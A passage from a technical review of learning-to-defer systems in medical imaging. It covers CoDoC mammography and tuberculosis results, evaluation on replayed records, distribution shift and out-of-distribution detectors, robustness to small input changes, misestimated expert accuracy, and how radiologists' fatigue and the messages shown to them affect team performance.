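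They tested both approaches on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. When the simulated expert gave only a yes-or-no answer, asking was no better than deferring, and neither did much better than the expert alone. When the expert's input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition, asking was up to about 5 points more accurate than deferring, with the largest gap when the system consulted the expert on 90% of images. Asking beat both the expert alone and the model alone only at coverage of 5% or less.

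The comparison gives asking an advantage, because the shares summarise several physicians' opinions while the deferral system received a single simulated answer, so some of the 5 points may come from the extra readers. Still, the result suggests that a hospital gains little from combining answers unless it also records how certain the doctor is or what they observed. Asking also leaves the final answer to the model, even after the doctor has looked at the case.

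### CoDoC and recorded clinical decisions

Simple triage, a form of the reject option, uses only the model's score to decide which cases go to a person. Palomba and colleagues list some applications of this kind as deferring systems, including a credit-scoring model that estimates its own uncertainty to inform the person who decides. Learning to defer also requires the expert's past answers.

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) meets that condition in a restricted way. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for diagnostic software that a hospital can't modify (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022). Its deferral rule receives only the software's confidence score z, not the image. The score is higher when disease looks more likely. The rule is trained on past cases for which the score, the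 clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis are known.

The rule maximises v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × specificity, where the hospital chooses the weight v. If z is below the software's cutoff, the software would answer "no disease". Deferring then helps with ill patients whom the clinician would catch and hurts with healthy patients whom the clinician would wrongly recall. With y = 1 for disease and m = 1 for a clinician's opinion that there is disease, the advantage of deferring at that score is

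$$A(z)=v\,P(z,\,m=1\mid y=1)-(1-v)\,P(z,\,m=1\mid y=0)$$

where P is a probability density over scores. Above the cutoff, the software would answer "disease", and the same reasoning applies to patients the clinician would clear. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. If v equals the share of patients who are ill, the objective is plain accuracy and the rule is the comparison of α with c, based on z instead of x. A screening programme would choose a higher v, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

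CoDoC estimates each density by smoothing the recorded scores, which helps when there are few ill patients to learn from. On large datasets, smoothing and a direct search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results, but smoothing did better with fewer than 1,000 cases.

The largest test used the British screening data on 25,856 women, whom the researchers followed for 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table gives the results as percentages.

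| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

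The last row is the strongest result because it improves on double reading in both columns. The programme would recall 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and human readings per case would fall from 2.1 to 0.7.

Dvijotham and colleagues also claim, with weaker support, that CoDoC with only the first reader is more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. This combination's specificity is 0.4 points higher, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so it detects about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They treated sensitivity as preserved because their test allowed a margin of five points. A screening programme might well decide that the gain in specificity doesn't justify the additional missed cancers.

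On American mammograms, with different software, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of human readings. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered it by over three points.

The tuberculosis results show when deferral is not worth trying. Radiologists and five commercial products had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Bangladesh, and a sputum test gave the reference diagnosis. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the products, but required a human reading for one in every three or four cases. It did not improve the two best products. Dvijotham and colleagues then trained a much more flexible rule on the test data itself, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. That limit was barely above the performance of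 the software alone. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it sets up a deferral system, although a rule that uses the whole image might still find a gain that a rule based on the score would miss.

Subgroup results from the British data support the idea that CoDoC learned something about the relative strengths of the software and the reader. For women over 70, the software had much lower specificity than the reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases without knowing their ages and recovered much of the lost specificity, but it did not outperform the reader. The study did not include a triage rule that ignored the clinicians' record, so it is unclear how much that record contributed.

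### From replayed answers to live use

All the CoDoC results come from past cases. When the system deferred a case, the researchers looked up the clinicians' original decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical", and Dvijotham and colleagues called for prospective studies, which would follow patients while the system is in use.

Replay assumes that clinicians would have given the same answers if they had received only the deferred cases. A reader in ordinary screening sees mostly healthy women, but under deferral would see a concentrated set of difficult images and know that the software had passed them on. This may make readers more careful or more suspicious. Palomba and colleagues cite a study of wildlife photographs (Bondi and colleagues, 2022) in which the way the system communicated its deferrals affected the team's performance.

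Recorded diagnoses can also favour the clinicians whose readings are in the data. In the American data, a case counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Most women had no biopsy, and doctors decide whom to biopsy partly based on the radiologist's reading. A cancer that only the software detected could therefore count as a false alarm. The 39 months of follow-up in the British data reduce this problem, because many missed cancers are diagnosed in that time.

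Researchers rely on replay partly because live trials need so many women. In a replay, every woman has both a recorded clinical decision and a software score, so each serves as her own comparison. A trial that assigns each woman to one kind of reading loses this advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in sensitivity from 67.6% to 71.0% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 2,900 cancers in each group, or roughly 180,000 women per group at the cancer rate in the British data.

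Smaller studies can still test parts of the system. Palomba and colleagues mention a pilot by Strong and colleagues (2025) that used a large language model as the deferring system for classifying disorders. A hospital could also run the deferral rule alongside its normal service without acting on the rule's decisions. This would show how many cases the rule would send to radiologists each day and whether its accuracy estimates are correct. To find out how radiologists perform on deferred cases, the hospital would have to start deferring. It could do this safely at first by having a second radiologist read the scans that the classifier keeps.

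## When the inputs differ from the training data

Once a deferral system is in use, it may receive more scans that are hard for its classifier, or scans unlike any in its training data. A change in the mix of familiar scans mainly affects how much the radiologist has to read, while unfamiliar scans can cause the system to choose wrongly between the classifier and the radiologist.

### A different mix of familiar cases

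Suppose a new portable scanner raises the number of unclear scans from 300 to 600 in every 1,000, while the classifier and the radiologist stay as accurate on each kind as before. The Bayes rule doesn't depend on how common each kind of scan is, so the system should still keep the clear scans and defer the unclear ones.

| Correct readings per 1,000 scans | 300 unclear | 600 unclear |
|---|---|---|
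| Classifier alone | 889 | 808 |
| Radiologist alone | 921 | 912 |
| Team, all unclear scans deferred | 949 | 928 |
| Team, radiologist has time for 300 | 949 | 868 |

Deferral now adds 120 correct readings to the classifier's total instead of 60, but it takes twice as much of the radiologist's time. A threshold that deferred 30% of the old scans defers 60% of the new ones, so the hospital has to reset it or find more readers.

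The system will keep assigning scans correctly only if its estimates hold for each kind of scan. An estimate that the classifier is right on 88.9% of all scans was correct for the old mix of scans, but the classifier is right on only 80.8% of the new mix.

If the estimates are slightly off, a simple bound limits the damage. Let e(x) be the amount by which the system's error at x exceeds that of the Bayes rule, which is never negative. Let ρ(x) be the probability of x in use divided by its probability in training. If ρ(x) is at most B everywhere, then

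$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[e(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\rho(x)\,e(x)]\le B\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e(x)]$$

Unclear scans have become twice as common and clear ones rarer, so B is 2. A system that was one percentage point worse than the Bayes rule before can be at most two points worse now.

### Why the mix matters for small models

A linear model often can't match the Bayes rule, so it has to do worse on some cases. Which cases those should be depends on how common they are. In the earlier example, half of the adults and half of the children have a bright spot, and a linear classifier can correctly classify any three of the four combinations of age group and spot. Suppose the radiologist now reads 90% of adult scans and 60% of children's scans correctly. The best team defers the one combination that the classifier gets wrong.

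| Combination deferred | Errors with 600 adults and 400 children | Errors with 900 adults and 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with a spot | 30 | 45 |
| Children with a spot | 80 | 20 |

A system trained on the first mix defers adults with a spot. At a hospital with few children, it makes 45 errors, while another linear system would make 20. More training data from the first hospital would not help.

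The standard correction is importance weighting, which *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces to Shimodaira (2000). Developers multiply each training case's loss by ρ(x), here 1.5 for adults and 0.25 for children. The 30 errors on adults then count as 45 and the 80 errors on children as 20, so the trained system defers the right combination. Developers can estimate ρ(x) from new scans without labels or expert answers, as long as the labels and the radiologist's answers depend on the scan in the same way as before. But weighting can't help with a kind of scan that is missing from the training data, because there is no case to weight.

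### Inputs outside the training data

Consistency guarantees nothing about scans from a machine outside the training distribution. The surrogate loss is an average over that distribution, so scans with zero probability don't affect it. Two networks can both reach the lowest possible loss even if one classifies every scan from the new machine itself and the other defers them all. The bound that Mozannar and Sontag proved for limited data has the same limitation, because it applies to new cases from the same population as the training cases.

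How the system handles unfamiliar scans depends on how its models extrapolate. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) points out that both the algorithm's answers and the router's choice of who should answer are extrapolations. Extrapolation can make a model overconfident. For example, if a logistic classifier's log-odds equal its single input x, and the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, its confidence is 95% at the edge of the data and 99.97% at x = 8, where it had no training cases. A model of the expert's accuracy can go wrong in the same way, and the two errors need not cancel.

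Suppose 100 scans arrive from a new machine, and the classifier would read 60 of them correctly and the radiologist 85. If the system mistakes them for ordinary clear scans, it will estimate that the classifier is 97% accurate and the radiologist 93%. It will then assign all 100 to the classifier, which will read 25 fewer correctly than the radiologist would have.

Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how noisy inputs affect predictions of both model and expert errors. The task was to detect fraudulent bank account applications in synthetic data modelled on a real dataset. On applications with heavy artificial noise, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.50, no better than guessing, and its calibration error rose from 5.6% to 36.2%. The models that predicted when simulated experts would be right also became less accurate when the noise affected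 numerical features, such as income.

### A test on photographs of the eye

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested whether learned deferral works as well on changed images as simpler methods that defer when a classifier is uncertain. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and kept a tenth for testing. All seven methods they compared used the same kind of network.

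The first learned method used the logarithmic loss from the same family as RealizableSurrogate. The second gave the outputs of several networks to a small additional network, which it trained with the joint softmax loss. Neither used any doctor's answers. Where the original losses contain 𝕀[m = y], Wundram and Baumgartner put a constant b, which gives

$$-(1-b)\log p_y-b\log(p_y+p_\perp)\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log p_y-b\log p_\perp$$

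Both losses treat the doctor as equally likely to be right on every image. With unlimited data, a model trained with either loss would follow Chow's rule and defer whenever the largest class probability is at most b. The uncertainty methods also reject doubtful images, so the study compares kinds of reject option. It can't show whether what a model learns about a particular doctor's strengths still holds when the images change.

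The simplest of the five uncertainty methods treats an image as most uncertain when the classifier's probability of glaucoma is close to 50%. The other four make ten predictions for each image and measure how much they vary:

- An ensemble trains ten networks from different random starting points.
- MC dropout switches off random parts of a single network.
- A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for its weights and draws ten sets from it.
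- SWAG also draws ten sets of weights, from a distribution fitted to the values the weights passed through during training.

These methods rely on the assumption that networks which agree on familiar images will disagree on unfamiliar ones. They can fail if all ten networks make the same mistake.

Wundram and Baumgartner scored each method by its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the images it kept. If a method defers the right images, this score should rise with the deferral rate. On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved at first, but one began to worsen at a deferral rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. Small changes in b also caused large jumps in the deferral rate, and each new value required training another model. The second learned method mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly.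 The simple probability method, the Bayesian network and SWAG improved as they deferred more, while MC dropout got steadily worse.

The researchers then added five levels of blur and five levels of random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, the second learned method got worse at every deferral rate, which means it was handing over images it would have got right. In the first learned method, a setting that should have increased deferral sometimes reduced it. Only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more, but the Bayesian network's uncertainty values were so small that choosing a threshold would be impractical. These results support SWAG more than they support uncertainty methods in general.

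The last test used photographs from the Chákṣu dataset, taken with a camera that was not used for any of the training images. No model classified them acceptably, with balanced accuracies between 44% and 55%. The second learned method missed every case of glaucoma. SWAG found 71% of the cases but correctly identified only 21% of the healthy eyes. The methods clearly failed overall, but the differences between them may be due to chance, since the reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 24 images with glaucoma and 117 without.

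Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on these images, because they considered it meaningless with such poor classifiers. But a hospital would most need deferral to work on images like these. The right response was to defer almost all of them, and a test could have shown whether any method did so. Their score could not have captured that response, because it measures accuracy on the images a system keeps, which is undefined if the system keeps none.

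Scoring only the kept images can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have glaucoma. One system defers 25 of them, misses the other five and correctly classifies every healthy patient it keeps. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, but a doctor who recognises 90% of the deferred cases would find about 22 or 23 patients with glaucoma. Another system defers nobody, finds 21 of the 30 and correctly classifies 85% of the healthy patients. Its balanced accuracy is 77.5%, although fewer patients with glaucoma are found. Deferring glaucoma images may therefore make the second learned method less harmful than its score suggests.

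As Wundram and Baumgartner acknowledge, the study covers one disease and only two learned methods. Artificial noise also only roughly approximates what happens in clinics. They considered adding realistic defects, but the training images already contained most naturally occurring ones. The study is good evidence that a trained deferral output can behave erratically on changed images, but much weaker evidence that hospitals should stop modelling their doctors.

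### Sending unfamiliar cases to the human

Gao and colleagues add a detector in front of the deferral system. The detector learns a boundary around the training inputs, without using labels or expert answers, and sends any case outside the boundary to a human. All other cases go through the ordinary deferral rule. Developers can adjust the boundary with a small set of cases collected after the inputs have changed.

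The researchers tested this on tasks in which a human or an algorithm chooses an action and earns a reward. In the digit tests, they trained the system on one kind of image and used it on another, with simulated humans. In the text test, five people had classified fragments of biomedical papers, and the researchers split the fragments so that the training and test sets differed. The table gives total rewards, which are comparable only within a row. In the digit tests, each correct answer added 1 to the total and each human decision subtracted 0.05.

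| Test | Human alone | Algorithm alone | Joint training | Joint training plus detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, mild shift | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| Artificial data, severe shift | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |
| Street numbers to handwriting | 34,835 | 30,098 | 35,109 | 35,120 |
| Handwriting to street numbers | 43,066 | 6,083 | 19,912 | 43,066 |
| Text, 30% of data for training | 425 | 347 | 327 | 425 |

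The detector made little difference when the shift was mild or the algorithm still performed well. It prevented a very large loss when a system trained on neat handwriting was used to read street numbers. In that test and the text test, however, it matched the humans' performance by sending them every case. This is a safe response to a failing algorithm, but a hospital that introduced deferral to save radiologists' time would not save any.

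Adjusting the detector also requires cases from the new conditions, and Gao and colleagues set aside 150 for this in the text test. A hospital with 150 such cases, all labelled, could instead compare the human's accuracy with the algorithm's directly.

A detector also raises false alarms. Suppose 50 scans from a new machine arrive with the usual 1,000, and the classifier is right on 60% of the new scans and the radiologist on 85%. A detector that catches 40 of the new scans and sends them to the radiologist adds 10 correct readings. If it also flags 5% of familiar scans, the radiologist gets 35 clear scans that the classifier reads slightly better, and one or two correct readings are lost. The radiologist now has 375 scans to read instead of 300. On days without new scans, the radiologist still reads the 35 extra scans, with no gain in accuracy.

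Pearson used the conformal sets of plausible labels described earlier to build a detector with an adjustable false-alarm rate. For each label, the method estimates how common cases like the new one were in training. It leaves a label out if the new case is less typical of that label than a chosen share of past cases, such as 95%. If no labels remain, the case doesn't resemble past cases with any label, so it goes to a human. Otherwise, learning to defer decides who handles it.

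A second method keeps a single deferral rule but makes its probabilities less extreme on unusual cases. It multiplies a model's log-odds by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as cases become less typical, which pulls the probability towards 50%. The table gives the average weighted error total per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056. Noise affected a fifth of the test cases, and five simulated experts handled 40% of all cases.

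| Noise added to | Learning to defer | Novelty rejection only | Detector, then learning to defer | Less extreme probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories only | 5.07 | 5.23 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Numbers only | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.06 | 4.93 |
| All features, low | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.18 | 5.17 |
| All features, high | 5.89 | 5.75 | 4.83 | 5.48 |

"Novelty rejection only" sends the least typical cases to randomly chosen experts, regardless of the experts' records. It did worse than learning to defer when noise affected only some features, and slightly better when noise affected all of them, though in that case the uncertainty ranges overlap. Combining the two approaches worked best.

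The detector had its clearest advantage under heavy noise, because it sends flagged cases to experts first, on the assumption that the classifier will get them wrong. The other method pulls the classifier's probabilities towards 50%, which still assumes that the classifier has an even chance of being right. If expert time is short, the system may use it instead on familiar cases where the expert seems to have a larger lead over the classifier. Making the probabilities less extreme also raised the classifier's calibration error on ordinary data, from 5.6% to 7.6%.

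If P(y | x) changes but the distribution of x does not, no method that uses only x can detect the change, because the scans still resemble the training data and the classifier remains confident. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists this kind of change among the situations in which a confidence threshold can fail. A hospital would notice it only by continuing to collect true labels, for example from lab tests.

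### Guarantees and what they cover

According to *Learning When to Stop*, a theoretical guarantee that holds under arbitrary changes in the inputs needs either assumptions about the problem or permission to abstain on some inputs. A framework called PQ learning allows abstention. The learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled new ones, and the guarantee limits both its errors on the new cases it answers and its abstentions on cases like those in training. The guarantee requires the true labels to depend on the inputs in the same way as in training. It allows the system to hand over every unfamiliar case, and it doesn't cover the accuracy of the person who receives those cases.

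Other guarantees concern small changes that an attacker makes on purpose. Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, includes such attacks in a wider programme of work motivated by the failures of AI systems on difficult and unfamiliar inputs. In general terms, robust training replaces the system loss with the worst loss an attacker could cause by moving each input a distance of at most ε:

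$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(r(x')\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]+\big(1-r(x')\big)\,\mathbb{I}[h(x')\neq y]\Big)\Big]$$

This version assumes that the alteration doesn't affect the expert's answer. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) showed that attacks can seriously degrade existing two-stage systems. The paper's algorithm, SARD, still performed well under the same attacks and has consistency guarantees.

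Robust training protects against changes of up to ε to inputs like those in the training data, but a new camera can alter an image by far more than that. Increasing ε can force the system to treat different cases alike. If a clear scan and an unclear scan are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and the system then has to make the same decision for both, even if it would be best to keep one and defer the other. Robust training is therefore useful against tampering, but it doesn't replace testing on images from the new camera.

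### Is the human better on unfamiliar cases?

Detectors are useful only if the human does better than the classifier on the cases they flag. As evidence that humans can, Gao and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-old children recognised unusual images better than the best algorithms, and evidence that people set better prices than algorithms for quotes with unusual features. Doctors plausibly have a similar advantage, but neither finding concerns medical images.

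Most of the experiments assume that humans have an advantage over the model when inputs differ from the training data. Gao and colleagues gave their simulated humans the same accuracy on handwriting and street numbers. Pearson assumed that noise would affect the simulated experts less than the classifier. Wundram and Baumgartner did not include a human.

The text test used real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm earned 82% as much as the humans when it was trained on 30% of the data, and 96% as much when it was trained on 70%. In a separate test without a shift, also with 70% for training, it earned 92% as much when human time was free and 98% as much when each human decision cost 0.05. The humans' large lead in the 30% case may therefore come mostly from the algorithm's small training set.

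Whether a radiologist has an advantage over the classifier probably depends on what has changed. A new camera may alter colours or contrast in ways that reduce the classifier's accuracy but barely affect the radiologist's. Heavy blur can remove details that both need. If blur lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 80% and the radiologist's from 93% to 75%, the classifier should still read those scans, and a detector that defers them to the radiologist loses five correct readings per 100.

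To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to train a system at one hospital, use it unchanged at another and record how well the second hospital's radiologists read the deferred scans. Sun and colleagues repeated their evaluation on further collections of X-rays, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which tests only whether a method works on more than one dataset.

A hospital can run a small version of this test by having the radiologist and the classifier read the same sample of flagged scans, then comparing both with a later diagnosis. If the radiologist is right on 80% and the classifier on 60%, and their errors are independent, 50 scans give a margin of error of about 17 points either way on the difference, just enough to confirm a 20-point advantage. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 600 scans. The radiologist's accuracy might change in the meantime, through the kind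 of fatigue that Mou and colleagues describe or through practice with the new images.

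## What a wrong prediction of the expert's error costs

A deferral system can badly misjudge a radiologist's accuracy without making more errors. In the running example, the classifier is right on 70% of unclear scans and the radiologist on 90%. If the system estimates the radiologist's accuracy at 71%, it is 19 points too low but still correctly defers those scans. At 69%, it keeps all 300 and gets 60 fewer right than the radiologist would. The margin is narrower on clear scans, where the classifier is right on 97% and the radiologist on 93%. Overestimating the radiologist by five points there would make the system defer all 700 scans, and 28 fewer would be read correctly.

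In general, let a and ĉ be the system's estimates of α and c at some input. If the estimates are in the same order as the true accuracies, the decision is right and the errors cost nothing. If the order is wrong, the loss is |α − c|. When the system keeps a case it should have deferred, α is greater than c but a is less than ĉ, so

$$\alpha-c=(\alpha-a)+(a-\hat c)+(\hat c-c)\;\le\;|\alpha-a|+|\hat c-c|$$

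because the middle term is negative. The same steps with the roles exchanged cover the opposite mistake. The loss on any case is therefore at most the sum of the two estimation errors, and averaging over cases gives the same bound for the team. With several experts, the proof in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* implies that only the estimates for the chosen action and the best action matter, so misjudging a third radiologist costs nothing on that case.

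This bound is often pessimistic, because small errors can reverse only close comparisons. If the two errors never add up to more than δ, the system goes wrong only where the true accuracies are within δ of each other. The team's excess error is then at most

$$\delta\cdot P\big(|\alpha(x)-c(x)|\le\delta\big)$$

With δ at five points and one case in five that close, the team loses at most one point.

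### Overrating and underrating the expert

The table gives the number of correct readings per 1,000 scans if the radiologist's accuracy on unclear scans falls but the system still defers all of them.

| Radiologist's accuracy on unclear scans | Old policy | Best policy | Cost of keeping the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 949 | 949 | 0 |
| 80% | 919 | 919 | 0 |
| 70% | 889 | 889 | 0 |
| 60% | 859 | 889 | 30 |
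| 50% | 829 | 889 | 60 |

At 60%, the team gets 90 fewer scans right than before. Sixty of those losses are unavoidable, since no policy can now do better than the classifier alone. The other 30 occur because the system overrates the radiologist enough to choose them over the more accurate classifier. The hospital therefore pays for 300 expert readings and gets worse results than it would with no expert.

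If the system underrates a radiologist who is still right on 90% of the unclear scans and defers none of them, the team loses 60 correct readings. This is a larger loss, but it only brings the team down to the level of the classifier. When a system's only mistake is to underrate the expert, the expert does at least as well as the classifier on every case it still defers, so the team can't do worse than the classifier alone. If it only overrates the expert, the team can do worse than the classifier but not worse than the expert alone. Overrating is therefore the greater risk for a hospital that already relies on good software, while underrating is the greater risk for one that adds software to a service run by doctors.

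Overrating the expert is also easier to discover, because it sends the expert cases whose answers the hospital can later check against the true labels. Underrating the expert leaves few answers to check, and Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when its expert has recovered.

### A classifier that depends on the expert

The difference |α − c| measures how far a policy falls short of the best use of the hospital's existing classifier. It leaves out any harm done earlier, when joint training fitted that classifier around the expert. In the example of 600 adults and 400 children, the jointly trained classifier misclassifies every adult's scan, while the separately trained one misclassifies only the scans of the 200 children with a bright spot. The radiologist reads 60% of children's scans correctly. The table compares the two teams when the radiologist gets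 worse at adult scans or is away.

| Radiologist | Team with specialised classifier | Team with ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right on all adult scans | 1,000 | 920 |
| Right on 60% of adult scans | 760 | 920 |
| Absent | 400 | 800 |

The ordinary team is unaffected in the second row because its classifier reads the adult scans itself. The specialised team loses 240 readings, but deferring the adult scans is still its best policy, so the cost formula gives zero. The specialised team's advantage disappears once the radiologist's accuracy on adult scans drops below about 87%.

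Leitão and colleagues support their warning about specialised classifiers, described earlier, with reasoning but no experiment. The nearest evidence is a small artificial test by Okati and colleagues, in which a specialised model paired with the wrong deferral rule had about 50% more error than an ordinary model with its own best rule. That test varied the rule but not the expert. Mou and colleagues varied the expert's accuracy, but they used a joint loss to train every system they compared. A direct test would train specialised and ordinary models on the same data, then weaken or remove a simulated expert and record when the models' ranking changes.

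The problem can arise, at least in theory, because a classifier's answers on deferred cases never count towards the team's error. The asymmetric softmax loss of Cao and colleagues gives some protection, because its guarantee also covers the classifier alone. If that loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, the error rates of the team and the classifier are each within ten percentage points of the lowest possible. But the loss can only get that close if the model is flexible enough, and a linear classifier is not flexible enough in the two-group example.

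The choice is easier for large networks, because the bounds from Charusaie and colleagues suggest that joint training improves them little. A hospital can therefore train such a classifier on every case and have it as a fallback.

### A different person

Recording more of a radiologist's answers reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if somebody else takes the next shift.

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) lists ordinary ways this can happen: a radiologist from a neighbouring hospital covers a staff shortage, a new colleague joins, or illness impairs an expert the system has already modelled. The paper illustrates the consequences with artificial data in three clusters. In one cluster the two classes are evenly mixed, so a classifier is right only half the time. Three experts are right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases respectively in every cluster.

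A system trained on the average of these experts uses the same deferral rule whoever is on duty. With the worst expert, it defers too many cases, lowering accuracy by 49 points on each mixed case it defers. With the best expert, it defers too few, losing 45 points on each mixed case it keeps. The average expert is right 58.7% of the time, so the best rule for that average would defer the whole mixed cluster. Keeping mixed cases from the best expert therefore reflects imperfect training as well as the use of an average.

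An expert who is wrong 99% of the time is hardly realistic. In further tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, each simulated expert always recognised some classes. When the experts' strengths differed most, the system trained on their average fell furthest behind one that adjusted to the expert on duty. Among radiologists with similar training and weaknesses, a change of person may make little difference to performance.

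### A different time of day

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) is the mammography study of 197 radiologists mentioned earlier. Specificity fell from 82.74% to 71.70% over the morning, rose above 81% in the early afternoon, and fell again to about 74% after 4 p.m. Sensitivity did not change significantly, so radiologists raised more false alarms when specificity was low but did not clearly miss more cancers.

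Even if the radiologist's accuracy on unclear scans in the running example fell by the full 11 points, to 79%, deferring would still be the better choice because the classifier is right on only 70% of them. The team would get 33 fewer scans right, but no other policy would do better. If the classifier were right on 85% of unclear scans, the same drop would make the radiologist less accurate than the classifier, and each deferral would lower the chance of a correct reading by six percentage points.

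We don't know whether such a drop occurs in clinics. The 197 assessments came from 197 radiologists, apparently one each, so the study compares different people at different hours. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but other differences may remain. The readings also took place in workshops, where a third of the cases had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening.

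Evidence from practice suggests the opposite. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. They measured the time since each reader's last break of 20 minutes or more. Over 200 consecutive cases, sensitivity didn't change, while the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Specificity was lowest in the first 30 cases of the working day, at 95.3%, and rose to 96.5% after the 90th. In part of the trial, the two readers of each batch went through it in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so differences between the women can't explain the trend.

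Time of day and time since a break are different measures, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study in which cancer detection fell slightly over a session and false alarms fell more. But their own study is much larger, and its readers worked in normal conditions, choosing their own pace and breaks. A hospital that moved late-morning cases to its software because of the workshop figures could easily be correcting for a decline its readers don't have.

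An expert's accuracy can still drift for other reasons, and ignoring the drift can make the system less accurate. Mou and colleagues simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three CIFAR-10H workers over a session. A system that ignored the changes was 0.9 to 3.5 points less accurate than systems that allowed for them.

### Deferral changes the expert

Deciding whether to defer each case separately is only guaranteed to give the best team performance if deferring one case doesn't affect how well the expert handles others. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops this assumption. It models each deferral as adding to the expert's workload, and the expert's accuracy as first rising with workload through practice, then falling through fatigue. A case that would be worth deferring on its own may therefore not be worth deferring if it leaves the expert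 too tired for a harder one.

The mix of deferred cases may matter as well as their number. If a classifier is weak on one class, the expert receives many cases of that class in a row and may stop trusting what they see, because they expect a more even mix. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested this with 226 people and 33,900 answers. In each test condition, the system deferred one class too often, while a control group received a more balanced set. The study concludes that imbalanced deferral may change people's accuracy and risks making the whole team perform worse.

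What the system tells the expert also affects the expert's accuracy. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred. For 20 photographs each, they were told the model's prediction, that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The table gives the participants' accuracy in per cent. The figures in the right-hand column are approximations derived from the averages the researchers report.

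| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4 | 56 |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9 | 59 |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues think participants took the message to mean that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, though they didn't measure effort, for example by timing the answers. Sessions took 20 to 30 minutes, so it is unclear whether any extra effort would last through a working day.

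The wording of a message shown to people can make their recorded answers misleading for a deferral system. Suppose the classifier is right on 60% of a set of photographs, and the system estimates from answers given without any message that people are right on 58.4%. It will leave those photographs to the classifier, even though people would have been right on 61.9% with the message.

Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy because wrong predictions hurt more than correct ones helped. Compared with no message, a message containing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had misclassified. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers. They also followed the model more often when they were unsure.

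The result depends on how the researchers chose the photographs, since the model was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. By that calculation, showing the classifier's answer on unclear scans, where it is right 70% of the time, would help the radiologist slightly. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew the model had deferred, but the other effects differed.

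Leitão and colleagues see another drawback of specialisation, which is that experts lose the model's advice. Fraud analysts, for example, use a model's score as one piece of evidence. The wildlife results suggest that advice on deferred cases does not always help. A system could also show its score selectively. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) cites an experiment by Noti and Chen (2023) in which people predicted the risk posed by defendants before trial. The system showed its score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the person's first estimate. People made better predictions this way than when they always saw the score.

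### Choosing what the expert sees

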